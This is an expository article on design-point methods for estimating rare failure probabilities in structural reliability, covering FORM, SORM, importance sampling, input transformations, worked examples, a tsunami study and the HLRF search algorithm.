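# Design-point methods for estimating small failure probabilities: FORM, SORM and importance sampling at the most probable failure point

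## Failure probabilities and standard normal space

Design-point methods estimate the probability of very rare system failures. They come from structural reliability, the branch of engineering that treats the loads on a structure and the strength of its materials as random quantities and calculates the probability that load exceeds strength. An analyst finds the combination of inputs most likely to cause failure, then uses a formula or random samples around that point to estimate the failure probability. Vořechovský (2022), in *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling*, traces the field to a 1947 paper by Freudenthal. He writes that the theory of the first- and second-order reliability methods, FORM and SORM, was completed in the 1980s, and considers them perhaps the most important results behind modern design codes. Two papers introduced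 importance sampling, the field's main sampling technique, to reliability engineers in 1983.

### Limit states

The analyst first writes everything uncertain about the system as a list of random inputs, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), with a joint probability density f(x). A limit-state function g turns each such list into a single number, and the system fails when g(x) ≤ 0. The inputs for which this holds make up the failure region. Its edge, where g = 0, is the failure boundary. The failure probability is the share of f that lies in the failure region:

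p = P(g(x) ≤ 0) = ∫ I[g(x) ≤ 0] f(x) dx

Here the indicator I equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub, 2023) uses the same definition and sign convention.

In the simplest case, g = R − S, where R is the resistance and S is the load. Suppose a beam's resistance is normal with mean 200 and standard deviation 20, and the load is independent of the resistance and normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 15. Then R − S is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation √(20² + 15²) = 25. Failure begins at g = 0, four standard deviations below the mean, so p = Φ(−4) ≈ 3.2×10⁻⁵, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

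Real problems are seldom this simple. Meinen and Steenbergen (2025), in *Application of the Rosenblatt transformation in First-Order System Reliability approximations*, study components with g = cR − h − hH, where the resistance R is normal and the two load variables h and H are dependent and follow different skewed distributions. Often g has no explicit formula. Papaioannou and Straub (2024), in *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes*, describe the usual situation, in which engineers can learn about the failure region only by running a computationally demanding model at one point after another.

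Many functions g share the same failure boundary. Doubling g, for instance, does not change which inputs fail, so p stays the same. With some algorithms, however, the estimate of p depends on which g is used. One is *subset simulation*, a sampling method that approaches failure through a series of falling thresholds on g. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) applies it to a system of two components whose failure probability is about 3.17×10⁻⁵. With a linear g for each component, the method gives that value. Replacing one of the linear functions with a logistic function leaves the boundary unchanged, but the estimate drops to 2.87×10⁻⁷, about a hundred times too low.

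### The cost of counting failures

Crude Monte Carlo draws N inputs from f, runs the system on each and takes the fraction that fail as the estimate of p. Each run contributes a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, so a single run has variance p(1 − p) and the average of N independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/N. Dividing by p² gives the square of the coefficient of variation δ, which is the estimator's standard deviation divided by its mean:

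δ² = (1 − p)/(Np)

For p = 10⁻⁶ and an error of 10% (δ = 0.1), N is about 10⁸. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that estimating a probability near 10⁻ʳ takes 10ʳ⁺² samples. The analyst therefore has to see about a hundred failures, however rare they are. At one second a run, 10⁸ runs take more than three years, and Monteiro and colleagues consider industrial codes that can use several days of processor time on one evaluation. With only a million runs and p = 10⁻⁶, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures, in which case the estimate is zero.

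The crude method has the advantage that neither the number of inputs nor the shape of the failure region appears in its formula for δ. For the same p, a problem with a thousand inputs and a jagged boundary therefore needs no more runs than one with two inputs and a smooth boundary. Vořechovský calls the method very robust and also quite inefficient, both because it makes no special use of g, f or the geometry of the input space. Faster methods exploit these, but risk relying on false assumptions.

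### Mapping the inputs to independent normal variables

Design-point methods replace the physical inputs x with independent inputs u, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The space of these new inputs is called standard normal space. For a single normal variable, the change is the standardisation u = (x − μ)/σ. TU Delft's *First-Order Reliability Method (FORM)* points out that this is the same step people take before looking up a value in a normal table. In the beam example, R = 200 + 20u₁ and S = 100 + 15u₂, so the limit-state function becomes g = 100 + 20u₁ − 15u₂.

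For a non-normal variable x with a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function F, the map to standard normal space is u = Φ⁻¹[F(x)]. F converts x to its percentile, and Φ⁻¹ returns the standard normal value at that percentile. An example in Papaioannou and Straub has a frame under a lognormal horizontal load (its logarithm is normal) with mean 50 tonnes and standard deviation 20. The map gives u = 0 at the median load of 46.4 tonnes, u = 3 at about 147 and u = −3 at about 15. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would instead put u = 3 at 110 tonnes and u = −3 at −10, a negative load. The map stretches the axes unevenly, so a failure boundary that is straight in x is generally curved in u.

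This variable-by-variable map works only for independent inputs. In 1952 Rosenblatt, in *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation*, gave a construction for dependent ones, which takes the variables in turn and conditions each on those before it. With the final step to normal variables that reliability engineers add, it reads:

u₁ = Φ⁻¹[F₁(x₁)], u₂ = Φ⁻¹[F₂(x₂ | x₁)], …, uₙ = Φ⁻¹[Fₙ(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

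For two normal variables with means m₁ and m₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the second line works out as

u₂ = [x₂ − m₂ − ρ(σ₂/σ₁)(x₁ − m₁)] / (σ₂√(1 − ρ²))

The numerator removes the part of x₂ that is predictable from x₁, and the denominator rescales the remainder to unit variance. The inverse of this chain turns independent samples into realistic dependent inputs, and *Deep Inverse Rosenblatt Transport for Structural Reliability Analysis* (2025) uses it for this purpose.

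The Rosenblatt transformation requires the full joint distribution, expressed as a chain of conditional distribution functions. *A general framework for data-driven uncertainty quantification under complex input dependencies* (2017) describes it as the most general transformation of this kind, valid for any continuous joint distribution, but adds that the conditional probabilities generally have no closed form. An engineer may well know only the marginal distribution of each input and the correlation between each pair. Der Kiureghian and Liu (1986) developed a method for this kind of incomplete information in *Structural Reliability under Incomplete Probability Information*.

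The Nataf transformation requires only each variable's own distribution and the correlation matrix. Ehre and colleagues set out the steps. Each input goes through its own map, zᵢ = Φ⁻¹[Fᵢ(xᵢ)], and the analyst assumes that the resulting z are *jointly* normal. Their correlations differ somewhat from those of x, because the maps are nonlinear, so for every pair the analyst solves for the adjusted correlation ρ′ that reproduces the known ρ:

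ρᵢⱼ = ∬ [(xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ] [(xⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ] φ₂(zᵢ, zⱼ; ρ′ᵢⱼ) dzᵢ dzⱼ

where φ₂ is the density of two standard normal variables with correlation ρ′ᵢⱼ. For two lognormal loads like the one on the frame, with ρ = 0.5, the adjusted value is about 0.52. Finally the analyst factors the adjusted correlation matrix as ΛΛᵀ, with Λ lower triangular (the Cholesky factorisation), and sets u = Λ⁻¹z.

The Nataf model relies heavily on the assumption of joint normality. A *copula* is the function that joins the separate distributions of several variables into one joint distribution. In *Quadratic Point Estimate Method for Uncertainty Quantification with Dependent Non-Gaussian Inputs*, Ko and Papakonstantinou (2026) explain that choosing Nataf is equivalent to choosing the Gaussian copula, which they consider too rigid where the real dependence is nonlinear. Vořechovský adds that many joint distributions fit the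 same marginals and correlations, and that the Nataf model may be unable to represent any of them. This matters a good deal for rare failures because a correlation of 0.5 between two loads does not determine how often both are extreme at once.

A different weakness of the Rosenblatt transformation is that the FORM estimate can depend on the order in which the variables are transformed. With n variables there are n! possible orders. Rosenblatt, writing with statistical tests in mind, acknowledged that an experimenter might try them all and keep the most welcome result, but replied that the same can happen wherever there are many tests to choose from. In reliability work, every order preserves the exact p, but the order can change distances in standard normal space, and FORM computes its estimate from a distance. Meinen and Steenbergen compared both orders for g = 8X₁ + 2X₂ − 1, with two exponential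 variables whose correlation was 0.5. Under the Frank copula, a common non-Gaussian choice, FORM gave 0.102 in one order and 0.114 in the other, against a Monte Carlo value of 0.087. Under the Gaussian copula both orders gave 0.098, because changing the order amounts to an orthogonal transformation of standard normal space, such as a rotation or reflection, which preserves distances from the origin. This is not true under the Frank copula. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either order, so a FORM result for inputs with non-Gaussian dependence is incomplete unless the analyst states the order used.

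### Distance, density and the design point

The density of n independent standard normal variables is the product of n one-variable densities. The exponents add, and the sum of the squared coordinates is the squared distance from the origin:

φₙ(u) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−‖u‖²/2)

The density depends only on distance from the origin, so its contours are circles in two dimensions and spheres in three. The documentation of OpenTURNS, a software library for uncertainty analysis, includes this symmetry in its definition of the transformation, so rotating the transformed variables must leave their distribution unchanged.

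It follows that the failure point with the highest density is the one nearest the origin. This is the design point u\*, also called the most probable failure point (MPP) or instanton, and its distance from the origin is the reliability index β:

u\* = the point that minimises ‖u‖ subject to g(u) ≤ 0, and β = ‖u\*‖

The definition assumes that the origin is safe. For the beam, the boundary 100 + 20u₁ − 15u₂ = 0 is a straight line at distance 100/25 = 4 from the origin, and its nearest point is (−3.2, 2.4). At this point, the resistance and the load both equal 136 in physical units. The resistance is more standard deviations from its mean than the load is because the resistance is more uncertain.

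Density falls steeply with distance from the origin. It drops by a factor of e^4.5, about 90, between distance 4 and distance 5, so most failures may lie close to the design point. Whether they do also depends on how much of the failure region lies at each distance, and therefore on the shape of the boundary.

Vořechovský warns that the design point, though called the "most probable failure point", need not be the most likely failure point in the original variables, because a nonlinear map distorts densities. For the lognormal load on the frame, for example, the origin of standard normal space corresponds to 46.4 tonnes, while the density in tonnes peaks at 40.

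### Sampling from another distribution

Importance sampling speeds up the counting of failures by drawing from a different density q, the proposal, under which failures are common. Multiplying and dividing the integrand by q leaves the failure probability unchanged:

p = ∫ I[g(x) ≤ 0] f(x) dx = ∫ I[g(x) ≤ 0] [f(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

The right-hand side is an average over samples from q, in which each failure counts with the weight f(x)/q(x). The estimator is therefore

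p̂ = (1/N) Σ I[g(xₖ) ≤ 0] f(xₖ)/q(xₖ), with x₁, …, x_N drawn from q

If a certain kind of failure is a thousand times as likely under the proposal density as under f, each such failure gets a weight of 1/1000. In standard normal space the formula is the same, with φₙ in place of f.

If q is positive wherever f is positive and the system fails, the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated experiments equals p. Elsewhere q may be zero, because safe points contribute nothing to the estimate. For example, if a system with one standard normal input fails above 4 and below −4, but the proposal generates only positive numbers, the estimate converges to p/2, and the missing half cannot be detected from the samples. Giving the negative side a tiny positive density makes the estimator unbiased, but most samples of practical size will still contain no failure from that side. The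 method's performance therefore depends on the choice of q, which in reliability work is usually a normal density centred on the design point.

### A running example

A two-dimensional problem is enough to try all of these methods on. Its inputs u₁ and u₂ are independent standard normal variables from the start, and its limit-state function is

g(u) = 5 − u₂ − 0.5(u₁ − 0.1)²

Papaioannou and Straub include this problem among their numerical examples, and *CSP-free adaptive Kriging surrogate model method for reliability analysis* (2023) uses it as a benchmark. The failure boundary is the parabola u₂ = 5 − 0.5(u₁ − 0.1)², which peaks at (0.1, 5) and crosses the horizontal axis at about −3.06 and 3.26. Points below the parabola are safe, including the origin, where g = 4.995. Points on or above it are in the failure region.

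With only two inputs, the exact probability is within easy reach. For a fixed u₁ the system fails when u₂ is at least 5 − 0.5(u₁ − 0.1)², so

p = ∫ φ(u₁) Φ(−5 + 0.5(u₁ − 0.1)²) du₁

where φ is the standard normal density of one variable. Numerical integration gives p ≈ 3.02×10⁻³, and Papaioannou and Straub obtained the same figure from 10⁸ Monte Carlo samples, enough for a coefficient of variation of about 0.2%. A real structure with a failure probability this high would be alarming. As a test case it is convenient, because about 33,000 crude Monte Carlo runs already estimate p to within 10%.

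## The first- and second-order approximations

FORM and SORM estimate the failure probability from a known design point u\*, without sampling. Both replace the true failure boundary with a simpler surface that touches it at u\*. FORM uses a plane, and SORM uses a paraboloid, which also matches the boundary's curvature there. Finding u\* is a separate optimisation problem.

### Linearising at the mean

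Engineers were already linearising g before FORM, but they did so at the mean of the inputs. *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) traces this approach to Cornell, who in 1969 defined a reliability index as the mean of g divided by its standard deviation:

β_C = μ_g / σ_g

When g is nonlinear, the analyst linearizes it at the mean point m. This gives the approximate mean μ_g ≈ g(m) and variance σ_g² ≈ ∇g(m)ᵀ C ∇g(m), where C is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The method requires one gradient and no knowledge of the input distributions beyond their means, variances and correlations.

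However, the index depends on how the engineer writes g. Haukaas gives an example in *FOSM & FORM*, a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia. A resistance R has mean 30 and standard deviation 5, a load S has mean 20 and standard deviation 10, and their correlation is 0.5. Failure occurs when the load reaches the resistance, which an engineer may write as R − S ≤ 0, ln(R/S) ≤ 0 or 1 − S/R ≤ 0. These conditions are equivalent for positive loads and resistances, but linearising at the mean gives indices of 1.15, 0.92 and 1.13, respectively. The resulting estimates of the failure probability, Φ(−β), are 0.124, 0.179 and 0.128.

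The disagreement can be far worse for rarer failures. For the beam of the previous section, writing g as R − S gives the exact failure probability, 3.2×10⁻⁵. With ln(R/S), the index drops from 4 to 3.85 and the probability nearly doubles, to 6.0×10⁻⁵. With 1 − S/R, the index is 5.55 and the probability is 1.5×10⁻⁸, about two thousand times too low. The mean point is far from the boundary, so the slope of a curved g at the mean poorly predicts where g reaches zero.

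Hasofer and Lind removed this defect in *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format* (1974). Consider a linear function of standardised inputs, G(y) = c + dᵀy, where c is positive and the inputs are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1. Its mean is c and its standard deviation is ‖d‖, so Cornell's index is c/‖d‖. As Haukaas points out, this is also the distance from the origin to the plane G = 0. The ratio and the distance differ for nonlinear functions, and Hasofer and Lind used the distance as their index. Since the distance depends only on where the boundary lies, rewriting g without moving the boundary leaves the index unchanged. All three versions of the beam problem now have β = 4, and all three of Haukaas's have β = 1.15. This invariance applies only to how g is written, so β can still change with the order of the variables in a Rosenblatt transformation.

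### From distance to probability

Hasofer and Lind used only means and covariances. In standard normal space, where the full distribution is known, the distance from the origin to the design point also gives a probability.

Because g is zero at the design point, its first-order Taylor expansion there is

g(u) ≈ ∇g(u\*)·(u − u\*)

The line from the origin to u\* meets the boundary at a right angle. If it did not, one could slide a little way along the boundary and get closer to the origin. The gradient of g at u\* therefore lies along this line, and it points back towards the origin because g falls towards failure. Reversing the gradient and scaling it to length 1 gives the unit vector

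α = −∇g(u\*) / ‖∇g(u\*)‖

which points from the origin to the design point, so u\* = βα. Substituting this into the expansion gives

g(u) ≈ ‖∇g(u\*)‖ (β − α·u)

The approximate system fails when α·u ≥ β. These points form a half-space, everything on the far side of a plane at distance β from the origin. The sum α·u = α₁u₁ + … + αₙuₙ is normal with mean 0, and its variance is α₁² + … + αₙ² = 1. The probability that a standard normal variable exceeds β is Φ(−β), so

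p ≈ Φ(−β)

This is the FORM estimate. It does not depend explicitly on the number of inputs, because only movement along α brings the linearised system closer to failure. The estimate is exact for a flat boundary. If the boundary bends away from the origin, the half-space contains safe points near u\* and the estimate tends to be too high. If the boundary bends towards the origin, some nearby failure points lie outside the half-space and the estimate tends to be too low. Neither error can be detected from the formula. The manual of the simulation software Ansys warns that FORM provides no measure of accuracy, whereas sampling methods provide a confidence interval.

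### The unit vector α and its use in design

The components of α show how much each input contributes to failure. Their squares add up to 1, and αᵢ² is the share of the variance of the linearised g that comes from uᵢ. Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues (2018), in *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis*, call these squares importance factors and describe them as a by-product of FORM. For the beam, α = (−0.8, 0.6), so the resistance accounts for 64% of the variance and the load for 36%.

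The components of α themselves measure how changing a variable's mean affects β. Raising the beam's mean resistance by one standard deviation, from 200 to 220, increases β by 0.8 and makes failure about 40 times rarer. Lowering the mean load by one standard deviation increases β by 0.6 and makes failure about 15 times rarer. An engineer can therefore use α to compare the benefits of stronger material and a lower load limit.

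With α defined as above, a positive component belongs to a load and a negative one to a resistance. TU Delft warns that software packages define importance factors differently. Its own page wrongly gives the sum of the components as 1, when it is their squares that sum to 1. It also assigns negative values to loads, which contradicts its formula for α. When the inputs are dependent, each uᵢ may combine several physical inputs, and αᵢ² then measures the importance of the combination. According to Papaioannou and Straub, approximations of variance-based sensitivity from a single FORM analysis work well when one failure mode dominates.

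Building codes use β to specify how safe a structure must be. The 2002 edition of the European standard EN 1990 recommends a β of at least 3.8 over 50 years for the strength of ordinary buildings such as houses and offices, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 7×10⁻⁵. The standard treats this figure as a basis for comparing designs, because actual collapses depend heavily on human error, which the calculation leaves out.

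Few designers run FORM themselves. Most instead use safety factors, which code writers choose with the help of α and β. At the beam's design point, the resistance and the load are both 136, so the factors are 200/136 = 1.47 for the mean resistance and 136/100 = 1.36 for the mean load. A designer can then check, without any probability theory, that the mean resistance divided by 1.47 is at least as large as the mean load multiplied by 1.36. The beam, which has β = 4, just passes. A code has to cover many structures with different values of α, so EN 1990 offers fixed ones, 0.8 in size for the resistance and 0.7 for the load. Their squares add up to 1.13 instead of 1, which is conservative. With β = 3.8, the real resistance falls below its design value with probability Φ(−0.8 × 3.8), about 0.1%, and the real load exceeds its design value with probability Φ(−0.7 × 3.8), about 0.4%.

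### Breitung's correction for curvature

Breitung compared linear and quadratic approximations of the boundary in *Asymptotic Approximations for Multinormal Integrals* (1984). He found that the linear approximation can have a large relative error, but the quadratic approximation becomes exact as failure gets rarer. His formula follows from Laplace's method, which approximates an integral dominated by a single peak. The method expands the exponent to second order around that peak.

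First rotate the axes so that one of them, w, runs along α. The other axes, v₁ to vₙ₋₁, lie in the plane that touches the boundary at the design point. Within this plane, choose the directions in which the boundary's quadratic approximation has no cross terms. Near the design point, where w = β and every vᵢ = 0, the boundary is then

w = β + ½ Σ κᵢvᵢ²

The κᵢ are the principal curvatures, positive where the boundary bends away from the origin. At a given v, the system fails if w is above the boundary, which has probability Φ(−β − ½ Σ κᵢvᵢ²). Averaging over v gives

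p ≈ ∫ φₙ₋₁(v) Φ(−β − ½ Σ κᵢvᵢ²) dv

The next step uses the shape of the normal tail. When β is large, moving the threshold outwards by a small amount t multiplies the tail probability by about e^(−βt):

Φ(−β − t) ≈ Φ(−β) e^(−βt)

At β = 4 and t = 0.1, for example, the true factor is 0.65 and the approximation gives 0.67. Setting t = ½ Σ κᵢvᵢ² and combining the result with the normal density of v produces the exponent −½ Σ (1 + βκᵢ)vᵢ². The integral splits into n − 1 separate Gaussian integrals, each equal to (1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2), so

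p ≈ Φ(−β) ∏ (1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2)

A single direction with βκ = 3 halves the FORM estimate, one with βκ = −0.75 doubles it, and a flat direction leaves it unchanged.

The formula requires 1 + βκᵢ to be positive in every direction. This means the boundary must not bend towards the origin as sharply as the sphere of radius β through the design point. If it bent more sharply than the sphere, it would cut inside it, and some other failure point would be closer to the origin than u\*. The value is therefore never negative at a true design point, but it can be zero if the boundary matches the sphere to second order, in which case the formula gives infinity. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, list the remaining conditions for the result to hold in the limit. The function must be three times continuously differentiable, with a third derivative that does not vary too abruptly,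 its gradient must not vanish at u\*, and there must be only one design point. Uniqueness is the hardest to check because it concerns the whole failure region, while the other conditions can largely be checked at u\*. Breitung and Hohenbichler (1989), in *Asymptotic approximations for multivariate integrals with an application to multinormal probabilities*, extended Ruben's 1964 results for regions with flat boundaries to regions with curved ones.

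The SORM formula becomes exact as the randomness of the inputs shrinks while the physical system stays fixed. In standard normal space, this magnifies the failure region. The distance β grows and the curvatures κᵢ shrink in the same proportion, so each product βκᵢ stays constant. The ratio of the SORM estimate to the true probability then tends to 1. The ratio for FORM tends to ∏ (1 + βκᵢ)^(1/2), so on a curved boundary FORM generally remains wrong by a fixed factor, however rare the failure. This limiting result gives no bound on the SORM error at β = 3 or β = 4, where strong curvature can make the error considerable.

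### Other second-order formulas

Much of the later work on SORM tries to improve its accuracy at moderate β. Hohenbichler and Rackwitz replaced the factor β in βκᵢ with φ(β)/Φ(−β), the exact rate at which the logarithm of the normal tail falls at β. This rate is 3.28 at β = 3, and its difference from β approaches zero as β grows. They also used importance sampling to measure the remaining error and turn it into a correction factor. They note that more computation can make the result as exact as desired.

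Tvedt added two further terms to Breitung's formula and later expressed the exact probability of a quadratic failure region as a one-dimensional integral. The integral avoids the large-β approximation but still treats the boundary as quadratic, so it helps little if the real boundary turns sharply a short distance from u\*.

Other methods avoid second derivatives. In point-fitting, which Der Kiureghian and co-workers introduced in 1987, the analyst finds points on the real boundary at a set distance on either side of the design point and fits the curvatures through them. If a simulation has small numerical errors, this can be much more stable than differentiating its output twice. *New Approximations for Reliability Integrals* proposes an asymptotic formula that turns the probability integral into an unconstrained minimisation problem. One version works directly with the original inputs,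 which is useful when transforming them to normal variables takes a lot of computation.

Breitung's formula needs the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of g, at u\*. *Adaptive Importance Sampling based Neural Network framework for Reliability and Sensitivity Prediction* (2020) describes the usual first step, a rotation that aligns the last axis with the gradient. The analyst then deletes the last row and column of the rotated Hessian and divides the remaining matrix by ‖∇g(u\*)‖. The eigenvalues of the result are the curvatures κᵢ.

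This calculation is trivial once the Hessian is available, but obtaining the Hessian takes a lot of computation. The Hessian for n inputs is symmetric, so it has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries, and an analyst who can only run the model and compare outputs needs roughly one run for each. For 20 inputs that means about 210 runs, and for 1,000 inputs about half a million.

### The running example

For g = 5 − u₂ − 0.5(u₁ − 0.1)², the point on the boundary g = 0 nearest the origin is u\* = (−2.741, 0.965), at distance β = 2.906. FORM therefore estimates the failure probability as Φ(−2.906) = 1.83×10⁻³.

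The gradient of g at this point is (2.841, −1), with length 3.012, so α = (−0.943, 0.332). The importance factors are 0.89 for u₁ and 0.11 for u₂. The only nonzero second derivative of g is ∂²g/∂u₁² = −1, so the second derivative along the boundary, in the direction (0.332, 0.943), is −0.332² = −0.110. Dividing by the length of the gradient gives the curvature κ = −0.037. The boundary bends slightly towards the origin, 1 + βκ = 0.894, and the correction factor is 0.894^(−1/2) = 1.058. SORM gives 1.94×10⁻³.

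The true value is 3.02×10⁻³. The moderate β explains little of the error, because the Hohenbichler–Rackwitz formula and numerical integration over the region beyond the fitted parabola both give 1.95×10⁻³. All of these estimates miss more than a third of the failure probability, and no better formula at this design point will recover it. The missing probability can be located from the equation of the boundary.

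### The same approximation in large deviation theory

Mathematicians and physicists derived the same approximation in other ways. Schorlepp and Grafke (2025), in *Scalability of the second-order reliability method for stochastic differential equations*, note that it is called SORM in engineering, sharp large deviation theory or precise Laplace asymptotics in mathematics, and the instanton method with one-loop corrections in physics.

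Large deviation theory studies how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink. It assigns each outcome a cost, called the rate function, and the cheapest outcome in the failure region determines the leading behaviour of p. For standard normal inputs the cost is ½‖u‖², so the cheapest failure is the design point and its cost is β²/2. Tong, Vanden-Eijnden and Stadler (2020), in *Extreme event probability estimation using PDE-constrained optimization and large deviation theory*, prove under suitable assumptions that

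log p / (−β²/2) → 1

as the event becomes more extreme.

This result concerns the logarithm of p, so the error in p itself can still be large. For the beam, e^(−β²/2) = e^(−8) = 3.4×10⁻⁴, about ten times the true probability. This estimate omits the *prefactor*, the quantity that multiplies the exponential. For a flat boundary, the prefactor is close to 1/(β√(2π)) when β is large, which reduces the beam estimate to 3.3×10⁻⁵. When the boundary is curved, the prefactor also includes Breitung's product, which accounts for the boundary's shape near the design point.

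The theory also covers inputs that are not normal, without first transforming them. The failure point that minimises the rate function then need not be the one with the highest probability density. Tong and colleagues work out the case of exponential inputs, where the two points can differ because the rate function contains a logarithmic term that is absent from the log-density.

### Thousands of inputs

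A simulation with random disturbances at every time step soon has thousands of inputs. Li and colleagues give an example with only two state variables that has 4,000 independent normal inputs over 2,000 time steps. Schorlepp and Grafke describe a common view among reliability engineers that SORM is hopeless in such problems because it is inaccurate and takes too much computation. They mainly answer the objection about computation.

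In Breitung's product, a direction with negligible curvature contributes a factor of almost 1, so an analyst needs only the eigenvalues that differ appreciably from zero. Tong and colleagues find these with the Lanczos algorithm or a randomised singular value decomposition. Both are standard methods that require only the products of the Hessian with a series of vectors, not the full matrix. The number of products is usually only slightly larger than the number of important eigenvalues. In a simulation governed by differential equations, each product takes two further linear solves, one forwards in time and one backwards. A direction contributes substantially only if the boundary is strongly curved along it and the inputs vary a good deal in it, and in many physical systems few directions meet both conditions.

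Refining the time steps adds inputs without adding much new physics, so it should not make the calculation harder. *Scalable Methods for Computing Sharp Extreme Event Probabilities in Infinite-Dimensional Stochastic Systems* (2023) presents a method that meets this requirement for systems whose noise has a fixed strength. For these systems, the absolute values of the eigenvalues have a finite sum even as the steps become infinitely fine, so the product converges and a limited number of eigenvalues approximates it well. One of the paper's examples is an extreme strain in a fluid governed by the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations.

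If the strength of the noise depends on the state of the system, the ordinary formula no longer has this property. Schorlepp and Grafke show numerically that when it is applied naively to the discretised equations, the computation required grows as the time steps shrink. They use a modified determinant that multiplies each factor (1 − μᵢ) by e^(μᵢ), where μᵢ corresponds to −βκᵢ. The exponential cancels the part of the product that fails to converge, and a separate trace term restores that part's finite contribution.

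These results show that a large number of inputs is not by itself an obstacle to using SORM. SORM is still not accurate for every failure region with many inputs, and Schorlepp and Grafke recommend starting an analysis with SORM and then sampling if the region is complicated.

### Estimating the probability of extreme tsunamis

Tong and colleagues tested these ideas on a tsunami model inspired by the 2011 Tohoku-Oki earthquake off Japan. Its random inputs are the slips of 20 patches along a fault below the ocean floor, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 metres. A model of the elastic crust converts the slips into a change in the sea floor, and the one-dimensional shallow water equations describe how the resulting wave travels towards the shore. The event of interest occurs if the average wave height over a four-kilometre stretch near the coast exceeds a threshold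 at any time.

The maximum over time is awkward to differentiate, so the researchers tried replacing it with a smooth approximation and, separately, treating the time of the highest wave as an additional unknown. The two approaches gave very similar results. Both use an adjoint calculation, a second simulation that runs backwards in time, to compute the gradient with respect to all the slips at once. The search for the design point took between 20 and 38 iterations for every threshold, although the estimated probabilities ranged from about 5×10⁻² down to 10⁻¹⁵.

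The design points also describe the most likely extreme tsunami, in which all 20 patches slip in the same direction, with larger slips in the middle of the fault. The sea floor rises on the side facing the shore and sinks on the far side. As the threshold increases, this pattern grows but its shape changes little.

About five eigenvalues were enough for the SORM correction at every threshold. The largest value of −βκ was about 0.5, which alone raises the estimate by a factor of about 1.4. The leading eigenvalues all had the same sign, which means the boundary bends towards the origin and FORM should give too low a value. In a comparison with 100,000 crude Monte Carlo runs, the FORM estimates did lie below the sampled probabilities, and the SORM estimates were closer to them. The researchers also tried linearising the wave model once, at the design point for the lowest threshold, and reusing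 the result for higher thresholds. This underestimated the probabilities and gave the wrong rate of decline, so the model has to be linearised again at each new design point.

Crude Monte Carlo was acceptably accurate only down to probabilities of about 10⁻⁴. For rarer events, the researchers compared SORM with importance sampling around the same design points, using 100 samples per point, and the two agreed well. This agreement is good evidence that the quadratic approximation describes the boundary near those points, but weaker evidence for the total probability, because 100 samples around one design point would probably miss a separate failure region elsewhere. The slip model is also simplified. It uses a normal distribution with mean zero, which makes both directions equally likely, whereas real earthquake slips usually go in one direction. An estimate of 10⁻¹⁵ therefore applies to this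 model, and not necessarily to real earthquakes. The study also used only 20 inputs, so it provides little evidence of how SORM performs with thousands.

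## Searching for the design point

To find the design point, the analyst solves the optimisation problem

minimise ½‖u‖² subject to g(u) = 0

Squaring and halving the distance does not move the minimum, and it makes the objective's gradient equal to u. The constraint can be an equality because the origin is safe. If g is continuous, the straight line from the origin to any point inside the failure region crosses the boundary at a smaller distance. Some attacks on neural networks use a similar search to find the smallest input change that alters the output.

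The derivation of FORM used the fact that u\* is parallel to the gradient of g. In the notation of constrained optimisation, this condition and the constraint are

u\* + λ∇g(u\*) = 0 and g(u\*) = 0, with λ = ‖u\*‖/‖∇g(u\*)‖

A point that meets both conditions may not be the design point, because the conditions hold wherever the distance to the origin is stationary along the boundary. In the running example they hold at (0.125, 5.00), near the top of the parabola, but moving along the boundary in either direction from there leads closer to the origin. The curvature rules this point out, since 1 + βκ is about −4 there and must be positive at a strict local minimum. A curvature check cannot establish that a local minimum is the nearest failure point overall, and a search from another starting point may reach a different solution.

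### The HLRF step

The standard search is the Hasofer–Lind–Rackwitz–Fiessler algorithm, or HLRF. Hasofer and Lind proposed it in their 1974 paper, and Rackwitz and Fiessler extended it to non-normal inputs in 1978. At the current point uₖ it replaces g with its linear approximation and sets that to zero:

g(uₖ) + ∇g(uₖ)·(u − uₖ) = 0

This equation describes a plane. The point of the plane nearest the origin lies along its normal, so it has the form u = s∇g(uₖ) for some number s. Substituting this into the equation gives s = [∇g·uₖ − g]/‖∇g‖², and therefore

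u_new = [∇g·u − g] ∇g / ‖∇g‖²

with g and ∇g evaluated at the current point. The algorithm repeats this step until the point stops moving. If g is linear, the first step lands on the design point from any start.

The running example has g = 5 − u₂ − 0.5(u₁ − 0.1)² and ∇g = (0.1 − u₁, −1). At the origin g = 4.995, ∇g = (0.1, −1) and ‖∇g‖² = 1.01, so the first step goes to −(4.995/1.01) × (0.1, −1) = (−0.495, 4.946). The next steps are:

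| Step | u₁ | u₂ | Distance from origin | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.995 |
| 1 | −0.495 | 4.946 | 4.970 | −0.122 |
| 2 | −2.248 | 3.781 | 4.399 | −1.537 |
| 3 | −2.712 | 1.155 | 2.947 | −0.107 |
| 4 | −2.738 | 0.974 | 2.906 | −0.0003 |
| 5 | −2.741 | 0.966 | 2.906 | −0.000004 |

The first step lands near the boundary, but close to the top of the parabola and far from the design point. The second moves sideways and ends deeper in the failure region. The search then converges quickly to (−2.741, 0.965), and β is correct to three decimals after four steps.

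### Why the search can cycle

HLRF is not guaranteed to converge, and Santos, Matioli and Beck (2012), in *New Optimization Algorithms for Structural Reliability Analysis*, describe it as efficient but not robust. The curvature of the boundary can prevent convergence. Suppose the current point is a small distance v to one side of u\*, in a direction with curvature κ. The normal to the boundary there is turned by an angle of about κv from the normal at u\*. The next point lies about β from the origin along the turned normal, so its sideways displacement from u\* is about −βκv. Each step therefore multiplies the sideways error by about −βκ.

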